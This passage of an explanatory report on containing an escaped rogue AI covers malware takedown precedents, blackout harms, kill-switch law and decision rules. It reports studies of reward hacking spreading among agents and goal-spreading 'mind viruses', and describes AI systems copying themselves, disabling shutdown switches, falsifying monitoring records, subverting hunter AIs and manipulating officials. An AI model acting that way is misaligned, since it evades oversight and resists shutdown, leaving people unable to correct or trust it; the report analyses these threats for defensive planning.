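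The removal of PlugX, spying software that a Chinese state-sponsored group used, was more careful. The French security company Sekoia had gained control of a server from which infected computers took orders, and found that PlugX would delete itself on command. The FBI tested the command to make sure it affected nothing else, then obtained nine warrants to use it on computers in the United States. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware* reports that by January 2025 the FBI had cleaned about 4,258 American computers and networks. The FBI told the owners only afterward, because the hackers might have adjusted had they known, according to TechTarget's *FBI removes Chinese PlugX malware from 4,258 U.S. computers*.

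That number may be only a small part of the total. Schneier's *FBI Deletes PlugX Malware from Thousands of Computers* reports the FBI's figure of at least 45,000 American internet addresses that had been in contact with the server since September 2023. One laptop can use many addresses, so nobody can calculate a removal rate from these figures. Whoever directed a hunt for a rogue AI would face the same uncertainty about *p*.

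PlugX also spread on USB drives, so it could reach computers with no network connection. SecurityWeek's *Self-Spreading PlugX USB Drive Malware Plagues Over 90k IP Addresses* reports that between 90,000 and 100,000 addresses were still contacting the server every day after the hackers had lost control of it. Sekoia had also developed a way to clean the drives, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* says the campaign mostly used the simple self-delete command because it was less intrusive. Any drive left infected could therefore start the spread again.

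In both operations, the police used the malware's own command system to make it delete itself. A rogue AI might have no central server, and its copies would have no reason to accept such an order. The police also had time, since the PlugX warrants alone spanned about five months. They relied on other governments to deal with computers abroad, while Vermeer's hunter would need to enter foreign computers even without those governments' consent.

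### Could the rogue AI turn the hunters?

Thousands of hunters would have to share records of where they had looked and what had worked. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found that bad behavior can spread through such records. The study ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code would fail. The rules forbade writing code just to pass the test, but an agent could honestly report the fault instead.

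In the main experiments, 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. When the shared record showed that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the result, 94% cheated, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw them in the record still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

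A hunter could cheat by reporting a machine as clean without removing the rogue AI. If an automatic check accepted the report, other hunters might copy the trick, and officials might believe that *p* was 60% when it was 45% and the rogue AI was growing. People would need to inspect a random sample of the machines reported clean themselves.

Vaid's results also suggest some defenses. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents copied a cheat that had no label, but only 12 did after an honest teammate posted a warning, and only 2 after two warnings. Warnings did much less once the system had accepted the cheat. The habit also faded when agents started fresh. A new agent given only its predecessor's notes cheated barely more often than usual, and when the large networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Operators could therefore wipe a hunter's memory after each job, though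 it would lose whatever it had learned about the rogue AI.

The choice of model matters too. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid mentions another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so a good record in one setting doesn't guarantee good behavior in another.

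None of this shows that a rogue AI could recruit the hunters. Vaid's agents broke a rule on a programming task after seeing teammates do it, but they did not change sides, and no opponent was trying to win them over. In most experiments, Vaid had started the cheating by planting the first example. The Hugging Face break-in shows that agents can also misbehave together without a planted example, but those agents too were following one another, not an enemy.

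*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing recruitment. The researchers gave one agent in a team of six a new goal and told it to spread the goal by messaging the others, who were supposed to be writing software. Harmless goals such as saving whales spread more easily than harmful ones. Agents running Gemini 3 Flash and two Chinese models adopted the belief that AI should dominate humans, and in one run they dropped their assigned work to pursue it. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 resisted it completely. A short warning in the agents' instructions made them almost immune, and agents with a job to do were less susceptible than idle ones.

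This is fairly reassuring, since a hunter would have a clear job and its makers would warn it. But Papadopoulos and colleagues developed their messages by simple trial and error. A highly capable rogue AI with a stolen or downloaded copy of the hunter's model could try millions of messages on it in private and send only the ones that worked. It could also skip persuasion and break into the hunters' control system, as police did with Emotet's.

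A hunter that had changed sides might be hard to recognize. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) compares the way agents change sides to an epidemic, in which one agent goes wrong by accident, others pick up the forbidden strategy from its messages and files, and some later correct themselves. The agents' weights stay the same, so operators who checked only that each hunter was running the approved model would find nothing wrong. Hunters that had joined the rogue AI would still have the passwords and data centers that people had given them.

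## What months without power and networks would do to people

Every last-resort measure except the hunters would deprive people of electricity, networks or the services that run on them. The number of deaths would depend mostly on how long the outage lasted. Engineers can restart an undamaged grid fairly quickly, as they did in Spain. But an outage could last months if leaders kept the power off to outlast an AI with plenty of diesel for its generators, if electromagnetic pulses destroyed equipment, or if the AI sabotaged the restart.

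### The first hours and days

In *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* (2021), Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues describe how one failure leads to the next, some within 24 hours and others over days or months. They mention that people might deliberately cut off the world's electricity to stop a rogue AI. David Denkenberger is an engineer who co-founded ALLFED, a nonprofit that studies how to feed people after global disasters.

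In the first hours, traffic lights go dark, electric trains stop, and shops can't take cards. Hospitals switch to generators, but people who use ventilators or oxygen machines at home have only their batteries. Most cell towers lose power by the end of the day. The Washington Examiner's *Warning* gives an estimate of 574 deaths and $35.7 billion in costs for a one-day blackout of the United States. That is about ten times as many deaths per person as reporters linked to the Iberian blackout, though they must have missed some.

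Taps run dry next, because utilities can no longer pump water into their towers, which typically hold about a day's supply. Sewage pumps and gas station pumps stop too. Food stays safe for about four hours in a closed refrigerator and about two days in a full freezer. Hospitals commonly plan for around four days without deliveries, so many would then need diesel while trucks were having trouble refueling.

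An internet shutdown with the power still on would be milder at first, because water pumps and refrigerators would still work. But shops order stock, banks move money and trucking companies assign drivers over networks. Denkenberger and colleagues warn that losing the internet could eventually have similar effects to losing electricity, since grid operators increasingly depend on the internet.

### The following weeks

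People who depend on medical treatment would start dying in large numbers before most people ran out of food. More than half a million Americans are on dialysis, and most would die within a week or two without it. About two million have type 1 diabetes and need insulin, which requires working factories to make and lasts only about a month at room temperature. Together, these two groups make up about 0.7% of the US population. *Non Food Needs if Industry is Disabled* (Abdelkhaliq, Denkenberger and colleagues, 2016) concluded that people could still meet nearly everyone's needs for water, shelter, medicine and transport in the short and medium term. Even if that is right, the exceptions would number in the millions.

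Cities are in the most danger because they need constant deliveries. *Assessing the Impact of Catastrophic Electricity Loss on the Food Supply Chain* (Blouin, Herwix and colleagues, 2024) modeled how food supplies depend on the grid, fuel, the internet, transport and workers, and checked the model against Venezuela's 2019 blackouts. It found that if the US grid took weeks or months to recover from a cyberattack, Americans would eat much less, but there would probably still be enough calories for everyone if people shared food fairly. If a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse hit most of the continental United States and recovery took a year, there could be famine.

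Nuclear plants are a common worry. *EMP commission estimates nationwide blackout lasting 1 year*, Energy Skeptic's repost of material from a House hearing, claims that reactors' emergency generators would run out of fuel after seven days, and that the reactors and the used fuel in cooling ponds would then melt down and catch fire, as at Fukushima in 2011. The claim comes from an advocate and is partly wrong about Fukushima, where three reactors melted down but the used fuel in the ponds did not burn.

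A blackout could cause nuclear meltdowns, because reactors keep producing heat after they shut down and must be cooled. The heat falls below 1% of full power within about a day, so the cooling pumps need much less electricity than the plant normally produces. A government that planned a blackout could fill the plants' diesel tanks beforehand and keep delivering fuel. Meltdowns would become likely only if those deliveries also failed, which could happen in a long and disorderly outage.

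### Where the 90% claim comes from

Many articles about EMP say that up to 90% of Americans would die within a year of a grid collapse. The number seems to have entered politics through William Forstchen's novel *One Second After*, in which 90% of the population is dead a year after an EMP attack. Congressman Roscoe Bartlett had read an advance copy, according to The National Interest's *Millions of Americans Could Die*. At a House Armed Services Committee hearing on July 10, 2008, he asked William Graham, who chaired the EMP Commission, whether the novel's death toll was realistic (official record published as *Threat Posed by Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) Attack*, 2009).

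Graham, quoted in High Frontier's *First Truths* (2016), estimated that about 30 million of the country's 300 million people, or 10%, could probably survive the loss of its infrastructure. The country had never experienced such a loss with a population that large, so Graham based the estimate on its earlier rural economy, in which people provided for themselves.

Other people repeated the number with more confidence. Pry told Congress that an EMP could kill up to nine in ten Americans. James Woolsey, a former CIA director, testified that there were two estimates, two thirds and 90%, according to Power Magazine. The hearing material on Energy Skeptic attributes the 90% to the Commission itself. But Lowell Wood, who served on the Commission, had put its estimate for a blackout of more than a year at tens of millions of deaths, "perhaps a great deal more." Graham later said, also more vaguely,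 that a year-long blackout "could kill millions, perhaps prove fatal to most Americans." A 2025 Townhall article that also quoted Forstchen still used the 90% figure and attributed it to unnamed experts.

Critics have looked for a published model behind the number and found none. Graham's reasoning is also weak. About 30 million people lived in the United States around 1860, but the land could have fed far more, and farmers have since brought much more of it under cultivation. In *Feeding Everyone if Industry is Disabled*, Cole, Denkenberger and colleagues estimate that North America could provide about 5,500 calories per person per day even at preindustrial yields, more than twice what people need.

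Getting food to people would be harder than growing it, but perhaps still possible. A person needs about 0.6 kilograms of grain a day to survive, so 340 million Americans would need about 200,000 tonnes a day. Twenty freight trains of 100 cars each could carry that, and American freight trains run on diesel rather than grid electricity. Someone would still have to find crews, run the tracks without signals, move the grain from the railhead, and give people clean water to cook it in. If a government could do even this much, a death rate of 90% looks very unlikely. If it couldn't, tens of millions of deaths would be plausible, though nobody has the evidence to give a precise number.

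### Growing food without fuel or fertilizer

Modern farms get much of their yield from fertilizer, pesticides, machinery and pumped water. In *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*, Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues (2023) estimated how much of that yield would remain if the whole world lost electricity. They studied corn, rice, soybeans and wheat, which provide 57% of the calories people eat. They divided the world's farmland into squares a few kilometers across and used a statistical model to relate the yield in each square to these farm inputs, after allowing for climate and soil. They fitted the model to 80% of the squares, checked it on the rest, and then used it to calculate yields with lower inputs.

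In the first year, farmers would have no electric irrigation and only about a tenth of the usual fertilizer and pesticides, but could still run their machines on stored diesel. From the second year, they would have no fuel, fertilizer or pesticides, and would depend on draft cattle to pull equipment and supply manure.

| Crop | Yield lost in year 1 | Yield lost in year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Corn | 30% | 48% |
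| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |

The most industrialized farms would lose the most. Losses in North America would average about 48% in the second year, and parts of Central Europe could lose 75%. Africa would lose less, about 26% in both years, because many of its farmers use few of these inputs now.

The real losses would probably be greater. Moersdorf and colleagues lacked adequate data on seeds, and most corn grows from hybrid seed that farmers buy every year. Their model also leaves out whether farmers know how to work without machines. The first-year fuel estimate seems optimistic too. The world has stored diesel equivalent to about 147 million tonnes of oil, and farming uses about 111 million tonnes of oil products a year. They set the gasoline aside for essential transport, but freight trains, most heavy trucks and hospital generators need diesel.

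However, people eat only part of what farmers grow. *Resilient foods for preventing global famine* (García Martínez, Behr and colleagues, 2025) reports that animals eat 36% of the world's crop calories and that another 9% go to biofuels and other uses. Giving all of this to people would increase the calories available to them by about 70%. The corn that the United States turned into fuel in 2022 could have fed about 600 million people.

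Together, these two results imply that if crops fell by 35% to 48% and people stopped using them for animal feed and biofuel, people would have 88% to 110% as many calories as today. That would be enough on average, since the world's food supply is now well above what people need and they waste a lot of it. But this assumes that other crops do no worse than these four, and that crops grown for animal feed in Iowa reach people in Lagos and Cairo.

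Cole and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by a cruder method. They assumed that yields would fall by about 60%, to preindustrial levels, and that people would halve food waste and stop using edible crops as feed or fuel. Farmers would plant more beans and peas to put nitrogen back into the soil, and spread ash from burned landfill wood for potassium. Food production would then meet 115% of human needs.

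That margin is thin, and the surplus food would be on different continents from many of the people who needed it. Cole and colleagues calculate that 280 million people might have to leave Europe and 160 million Africa, mostly for North America, on wind-powered ships. They estimate that Africa's stored food would last only 1.7 months, so about 3 million people a day would have to leave before it ran out. They think other foods, such as fish and calories extracted from leaves, would probably make these moves unnecessary. They also say that they considered only what is technically possible and left out economics and politics, which cause most modern famines.

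Food might also run out before the first harvest. Estimates of the world's food stocks range from about four to seven months of consumption. A blackout in the Northern Hemisphere's spring, when farmers have to plant and last year's grain is running down, would be much worse than one just after the harvest. People who shut off the power deliberately could choose the season if they had time to wait.

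Nearly all of this research comes from ALLFED and its collaborators, so the studies are not independent confirmation of one another. They are still much better evidence than the 90% claim because other researchers can check and change their assumptions.

### What preparation would change

Denkenberger and colleagues propose a preparation plan costing about $30 million. About $5 million would buy ten shortwave radio stations that can transmit across oceans and 4,000 receivers with their own power, kept disconnected from the grid. Each receiver could print messages, and 80% of the world's population would live within about 40 kilometers of one, a day's journey without a motor vehicle. The rest would pay for government plans and for instructions on treating water, making hand tools and hitching animals to cars. The organizers would test these instructions on people with no training.

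Protecting the world's grids against solar storms and HEMP would cost around $100 billion by the same paper's estimate, more than 3,000 times as much as the cheap plan. The cheap plan would let people know in the first days that a plan existed and where to go, which might prevent some of the panic that makes food distribution fail, but it would not keep the power on. Its effect is very uncertain. Attendees at a 2018 conference on effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, gave answers implying that it would prevent about 40% of the long-term damage from a global loss of industry. Anders Sandberg, one of the paper's authors, estimated that it would prevent 3%.

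García Martínez and colleagues recommend that governments write a "reverse roadmap" for temporarily returning to simpler farming, water and energy systems. Cuba's experience after the Soviet collapse, when it lost most of its imported fuel and fertilizer, could be a partial guide. Governments could also agree in advance not to ban food exports, and make biofuel rules flexible enough to free corn for food in an emergency. Even governments that doubt the risk of rogue AI would have reason to prepare, since a solar storm could cause the same shortages.

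### Why a worldwide outage is worse

In 2017 Hurricane Maria destroyed much of Puerto Rico's grid, and some homes waited almost a year for power. About 3,000 more people died in the following months than expected, roughly 0.1% of the population. A major reason the toll was so far below 90% is that ships and planes kept bringing food, fuel, generators and repair crews from places that still had electricity, and there would be no such places in a worldwide outage.

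*No Place to Hide* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026) notes that after the eruption of Mount Tambora in 1815 ruined harvests, Europe avoided famine only through imports from Russia. Today about two thirds of countries import more food than they export, according to *Resilience to abrupt global catastrophic risks disrupting trade*. These countries could run short of food even if their own farms were unharmed, because exporters that feared shortages might keep their food at home.

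Repairs would also be slower. Large transformers, which change the voltage between power lines and the rest of the grid, are often custom-made, so utilities have few spares that fit. In 2023 Moersdorf and colleagues put the normal wait for a new one at 12 to 24 months. Factories abroad can replace one country's transformers, but if every country lost them, those factories would have no power, and neither would the steelworks and copper smelters that supply them. A worldwide shutdown that left the transformers intact would be far less dangerous than a worldwide HEMP, because they wouldn't need replacing.

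Other industries depend on one another in the same way. Jehn and colleagues note that Japan's production fell by about 80% in World War II, more than its industrial capacity did, presumably because working factories could not run without parts from destroyed ones. Restarting a grid also requires long-distance communication, so cutting power and networks together would make it harder to restore either.

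Jehn and colleagues consider Australia and New Zealand the most likely to cope well with this kind of disaster, if they can keep trading, followed by Switzerland and Uruguay, which have hydroelectric power. These four countries could eventually help others recover, but they have less than 0.6% of the world's population.

### The break-even test

If we count only people now alive, a measure that kills some percentage of them is justified only if it lowers the chance of everyone dying by more than that many percentage points. A measure that killed 1% of humanity, about 83 million people, would have to lower that chance by more than one percentage point, and one that killed 10%, about 830 million, by more than ten.

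Under the test, killing people and failing to save them are equally bad, a view many people reject. The test also doesn't account for who dies, though a global blackout would kill many people in countries that never agreed to it. A measure that fails the test is therefore hard to defend, but one that passes might still be wrong.

The threshold depends heavily on how long the outage lasts. At 574 deaths a day, a two-day American blackout would kill about one in 300,000 Americans. Even a very small reduction in the chance of extinction would justify losing the same share of humanity. The daily toll would rise quickly once water, medicine and food ran short, so a failed restart could make a justified measure unjustified. Leaders unsure about *c* should use its average, which can depend mostly on the worst case. For example, a measure with a 90% chance of killing 1% of humanity and a 10% chance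 of killing half has an average toll of 5.9%.

If the measure might fail, the risk from the AI has to be higher to justify using it. Let *r* be the chance that the AI kills everyone if nobody acts, *w* the chance that the measure removes this danger, and *c* the share of people the measure would kill. The measure lowers the risk from the AI by *r* × *w*, so the simple test requires *r* × *w* to be more than *c*. This is slightly too strict, because some of the people the measure kills would have died anyway. Allowing for that, *r* has to be more than *c* / (*c* + *w* − *cw*).

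| Chance that the measure works | Risk needed if it kills 1% | Risk needed if it kills 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 10% |
| 50% | 2% | 18% |
| 10% | 9% | 53% |
| 1% | 50% | 92% |

If a global HEMP killed 10% of humanity and had a 1% chance of stopping the AI, leaders would need to be 92% sure that everyone would otherwise die. Vermeer's scenario involves a catastrophic threat, which need not mean extinction. If the AI would kill only half of humanity, the required probability would roughly double in cases where it was small to begin with.

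Counting future generations adds to the harm of extinction, which would prevent everyone who might have lived later, but it can also add to the harm of a long global outage. Suppose people value all future generations nine times as much as everyone alive today. Losing everyone is then ten times as bad, and the threshold for drastic measures would fall to a tenth of its previous level if the outage harmed only people alive today. But the outage could harm future generations too, if civilization never fully recovered or came back with worse values or governments. In the paper by Denkenberger and colleagues, the conference attendees' average estimate was that a global loss of industry would destroy 16% of humanity's long-term potential. Sandberg's average was 7%.

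| How people count future generations | Threshold if the measure kills 1% | Threshold if it kills 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 1% | 10% |
| Nine times the present, no lasting damage | 0.1% | 1% |
| Nine times the present, 7% lasting damage | 6.4% | 7.3% |
| Nine times the present, 16% lasting damage | 14.5% | 15.4% |

If a measure does lasting damage, the number of people it kills hardly affects the threshold, and caring more about the future can make it harder to justify. The 7% and 16% are guesses, and the conference answers were especially rough because attendees chose from wide ranges. The estimates also concern a complete loss of industry, so they are little help in judging a shutdown that ends after a week. But they are a good reason not to assume that future generations' interests always favor the drastic option.

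The test also has to include the damage a failed blackout would do to humanity's defenses, because people without power, food or communications would be less able to fight the AI. Suppose the AI has a 20% chance of killing everyone, and a blackout has a 50% chance of removing the danger. If a failed blackout left the risk at 20%, the overall risk would fall to 10%, and the blackout would be just about worth it even if it killed 10% of humanity. If failure raised the risk to 30%, the overall risk would fall only to 15%, and a blackout that killed 10% of humanity would no longer be justified. If failure raised it to 40%, the overall risk would stay at 20%, and the blackout would be a mistake even if it killed only a few hundred people on home ventilators.

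## Who would give the order, and whether it would come in time

The break-even test requires an estimate of the risk from the AI, which leaders would have to make while the AI was spreading. Their evidence would be weak at the start, when local measures that did little damage could still work, and by the time it was strong, only more damaging measures would be left.

### Why waiting is tempting

The table shows how the choice might change as an escape went on.

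| What people have seen | What might still stop the AI | Who has to agree |
|---|---|---|
| One odd alert from a monitoring system | Pausing one agent | An engineer on duty |
| Signs that the AI has copied its weights to a rented machine | Disconnecting that site, then switching it off | A cloud company, perhaps a judge |
| Copies in several countries | Closing borders to internet traffic, releasing hunter AIs | Several governments |
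| Deaths and failing services | Long blackouts, bombing, HEMP | Heads of government, some of whom distrust one another |

Acting early can be worthwhile even when the alarm is probably false. Suppose an alarm at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being real, and a one-day shutdown would prevent $1 trillion of damage if it is. The expected benefit is $1 billion, more than twice the roughly $460 million that customers pay AWS each day. If the shutdown cost ten times that daily revenue, a chance of about 1 in 200 would still justify it. But the official giving the order would know beforehand that it would almost certainly disrupt millions of people's work for nothing.

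Warning systems can have the same bias toward waiting. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) propose a warning scale from 0 to 5. Behavior seen only in research is level 1, and isolated incidents in real use are level 2. Level 4 involves widespread incidents and measurable harm. By level 5, corrective measures no longer work and few options for containment remain. This scale suits a gradual loss of control, which they consider most likely. But a highly capable AI's first escape could count as an isolated incident, and so be rated level 2 on the day when the AI was easiest to stop.

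AI companies have not settled the matter either. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. They also warn that containment may fail if the AI gains control of enough resources before anyone detects it.

One solution is to make action the default. Since the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's responders have had to pause a suspicious agent unless they can identify the alert as a false alarm within 30 minutes, according to Axios. A government could use a similar rule to disconnect a single data center, which it can reconnect the same day, but it would be reckless to use one for a national blackout.

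### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of Robot Insurgency, a two-hour exercise that RAND held in 2025 to test how officials might handle a crisis like this. The players acted as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis, and a facilitator played the national security adviser. Each run had 11 to 14 players. Current or former government officials filled 17 of the 50 places across the four runs, and analysts filled the rest.

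In the first turn, players learned of a huge cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and similar attacks were reported worldwide. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, investigators had confirmed that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, were spreading through the world's computer systems and had begun taking over factories. The agents did not communicate, and their motives were unknown.

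What players wanted to do in the first turn depended mostly on whom they suspected.

| Suspected attacker | Response that players favored | China's role |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to forestall Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable partner |
| Rogue AI | Lock down networks quickly to stop the AI from spreading | Necessary partner |

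The United States could not easily mobilize against China while asking for its close cooperation. If it sent warships toward Taiwan because of something a rogue AI had done, it would probably lose China's help with the copies in Chinese data centers. If it told China which American networks were failing and China turned out to be the attacker, it would help the enemy choose its next targets. Chinese leaders would face the same problem, and they might reasonably suspect an American attack because most of the world's AI chips are in the United States.

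Players therefore looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centers that the attacker might have compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. Isolating a data center is one of the gentlest measures against a rogue AI, so a government could take at least that step before it had identified the attacker.

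When the players were unsure whether more attacks were coming, they leaned toward more aggressive and preventive action, even if it was disruptive. Hesitation may therefore be a greater danger before the first deaths than after them. Once people have died, leaders might act quickly against the wrong opponent.

The players also doubted that the government could carry out a large shutdown. They did not know which systems to unplug first and fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. In the second turn, their ideas for counterattacks ranged from isolating one infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. One group pointed out that the AI had probably compromised the communications they would need to coordinate any of this. All four groups wanted the United States to set up a back channel with China about rogue AI before a crisis.

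Two groups discussed what to tell the public and could not agree. Some players thought civilians might have to help by destroying dangerous machines, while others feared that civilians would wreck equipment needed to end the crisis.

The exercise is good evidence of what informed people find difficult, but it offers little evidence of which measures would work. It was also easier than a real crisis in one important way, because RAND told the players in the second turn that AI agents were responsible. A real committee might never get such a clear answer. The AI could also keep spreading during the week between the turns. If it doubled its copies every day, as in the race against hunters described earlier, each copy would have become 128 by the time the committee met again.

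### What an order has to contain

No one could carry out an order to "shut it down" until officials had worked out where to intervene and who could do it. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares an AI kill switch with the emergency systems that halt a refinery or chemical plant when conditions become dangerous. A refinery's designers know where the valves are, but people can intervene in AI at many levels, from the chips to the software and the network, and a different organization may control each one.

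An intervention at any level can be narrow or broad. A network operator can block one address or cut the connections between many, and a data center operator can disconnect one chip or the whole building. MuleSoft, which Salesforce owns, sells a switch that lets customers halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, according to Axios. Broader actions usually cause more disruption, so Feldgoise and colleagues look for the least disruptive action, or combination of actions, that would stop the incident.

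The table applies their questions to an easy case and a hard one.

| Question | Agent on its developer's servers | Widely spread AI |
|---|---|---|
| Where is it running? | The developer's records show where | People have a partial list at best |
| What is the least disruptive action that would stop it? | Ending the session or revoking its passwords | Possibly nothing would stop it, though several actions together might contain it |
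| Who controls that action, and how can officials reach them? | A few employees who are on call | Thousands of chip owners, carriers and utilities in many countries |
| How will people check that it worked? | By inspecting the machines and the logs | By taking independent measurements at every known site, and searching for unknown ones |

Each answer depends on the one before it. If officials do not know where the AI is running, they cannot choose a narrow action, and a broad action requires more people to cooperate. In the worst case, the order would have to go to everyone who owns suitable chips, including people no government has identified. Officials could answer some of the questions before an emergency by compiling a list of who controls what, with phone numbers that someone answers at night, and testing it every few months.

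The people who receive the order also need a way to verify it. A rogue AI could send a false order to shut down the companies that were hunting it, or a false message canceling a real order. Governments could give operators codes on paper and a separate phone line for confirming orders. The codes would need to cover cancellations too, since an operator who had just shut down a profitable site might be eager to believe the emergency was over.

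### What the law allows

The United States has no general law that lets officials order the shutdown of a dangerous AI, but they can sometimes use other powers. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department used export controls to temporarily block access to new Anthropic models about a month before the Hugging Face break-in. The controls worked through the developer. Federal power over electricity is poorly suited to shutting down an AI, as the section on power cuts explains.

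The best-known proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), which Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced in the House on July 23, 2026. It would require large AI companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems. It would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to slow down, restrict or shut down its AI, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours or go to court, but asking for reconsideration would not suspend the order.

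The conditions for such an order are fairly broad. The Secretary would have to find that an incident had already occurred, but nobody would need to have died. The AI would only need to have interfered with an instruction to shut down, hidden its actions from monitoring, or pursued a goal its developer did not intend. Officials could therefore act early if they knew what was happening.

The people who would give the order might not know in time, because companies would have 15 days to report an incident. If the AI doubled its copies every day, one copy could become about 33,000 in that time. The fines may also be too small to make a company obey. A company could be fined up to $20 million a day for defying an order, but if it earned more than $7.3 billion a year from its AI, it would take in more than the fine. A court could still force the company to comply.

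The bill appears not to cover the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI disclosed two days before Lieu and Moran introduced it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers AI systems offered to other people and excludes incidents during structured testing. The break-in began during a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. A lawyer could argue that the test ended when the agents left their controlled environment, but the model would still be unreleased.

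The bill would do little about copies outside the company's own systems. It covers companies that earned at least $500 million in the previous year from an AI that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop. This could include a cloud company that sells access to another developer's model. It would not include a cloud company that only rents out chips, the carriers and utilities that serve its buildings, or a person running downloaded weights. If an AI had copied its own weights to outside computers, the government could order the developer to shut it down, but the developer would have no way to do it.

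In late November, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, who becomes chair of the House Democratic caucus in January, wanted Congress to pass it by the end of the year. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported in September that a similar Senate proposal had no timetable for a vote. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, wrote the same week that the chance to act before the midterm elections was essentially gone.

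In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order that revived parts of a bill he had vetoed in 2024, including a kill switch, according to *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026). The order asked experts to consider a kill switch but did not require one, as *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (CBS News, 2026) explains.

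California's recommendations, published on November 18, include giving the state authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) reports that the power would apply when an AI company refused to contain its own system. Developers would have to show that they could shut down their models. They would also have to report critical incidents within 48 hours. Current state law, which CounselStack reproduces, allows 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

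California's legislature can take up new bills from December 7, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work for "real shutdown authority." A federal law could still limit what the state does. The original version of the FRONTIER Act, another House bill, would have barred states from adding new rules on incident reporting, though one of its sponsors has since proposed keeping stronger state laws.

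The British government rejected calls for a kill switch in September 2026, as Hale (2026) reported in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*. The title continues "created in the US." The fact that an AI may be American is a fair objection to a switch that works only on British developers, but a weaker one to a switch for British data centers, since an American AI could be running in one.

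| Law or proposal | Status | Who could receive a shutdown order | Reach beyond the developer's own systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | In a House committee in late November 2026 | Large companies that offer the AI to others | Slight, through companies that host someone else's model |
| California's current reporting law | In force | Nobody | None |
| California's November recommendations | Not yet law | AI companies that refuse to act | None in the published summary |
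| British kill switch | Rejected by the government in September 2026 | Nobody | None |

A switch with wider reach would have to be in the chips, the buildings or the networks. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed AI chips that would work only with valid authorization, Axios reports. If that authorization had to be renewed often, a chip would stop unless somebody approved it, so delay would help people rather than the AI. But countries would have to agree to build the mechanism into all advanced chips, and engineers would have to protect it from a capable attacker. The millions of chips already sold would not have it, and 20 of them are enough to run one copy of the AI.

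### How the AI might respond

An AI that expected a shutdown could try to prevent the order, delay it or make it too painful to carry out. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* reports that developers have already caught models trying to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable a switch. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues collect evidence that AI systems can also fabricate data, behave differently when they detect a test, and target vulnerable users for manipulation. Much of this evidence comes from experiments designed to provoke such behavior, so it is a better guide to what models can do than to how often they would do it.

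A rogue AI could probably protect itself most easily by falsifying records, because nobody has a reason to give an order if monitoring shows nothing wrong. Officials should therefore have some evidence that does not pass through computers the AI could control, such as a technician's reading of a building's electricity meter. Such checks would catch a busy data center that was supposed to be idle, but could easily miss one copy of the AI running among thousands of ordinary jobs.

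The AI could also try to manipulate the people who decide. It might persuade one official that the evidence was weak, threaten another, and tell a third that a gentler plan was nearly ready. If the order required everyone's agreement, the AI would need to sway only one of them to block it. Suppose five officials share the decision, and the AI independently has a 20% chance of talking each one out of a justified order and a 2% chance of tricking each one into an unjustified one.

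| Officials who must agree | Chance that a justified order goes out | Chance of a false order |
|---|---|---|
| Any 1 of 5 | 99.97% | 9.6% |
| Any 2 of 5 | 99.3% | 0.4% |
| Any 3 of 5 | 94% | Less than 0.01% |
| All 5 | 33% | Almost zero |

Requiring two or three officials to agree works much better in this example than requiring one or all five, though the numbers are invented. Real officials would not be independent if they all read the same false report, so they should get their evidence from different people. Two officials could be enough for a measure that is easy to reverse, but a blackout should require more.

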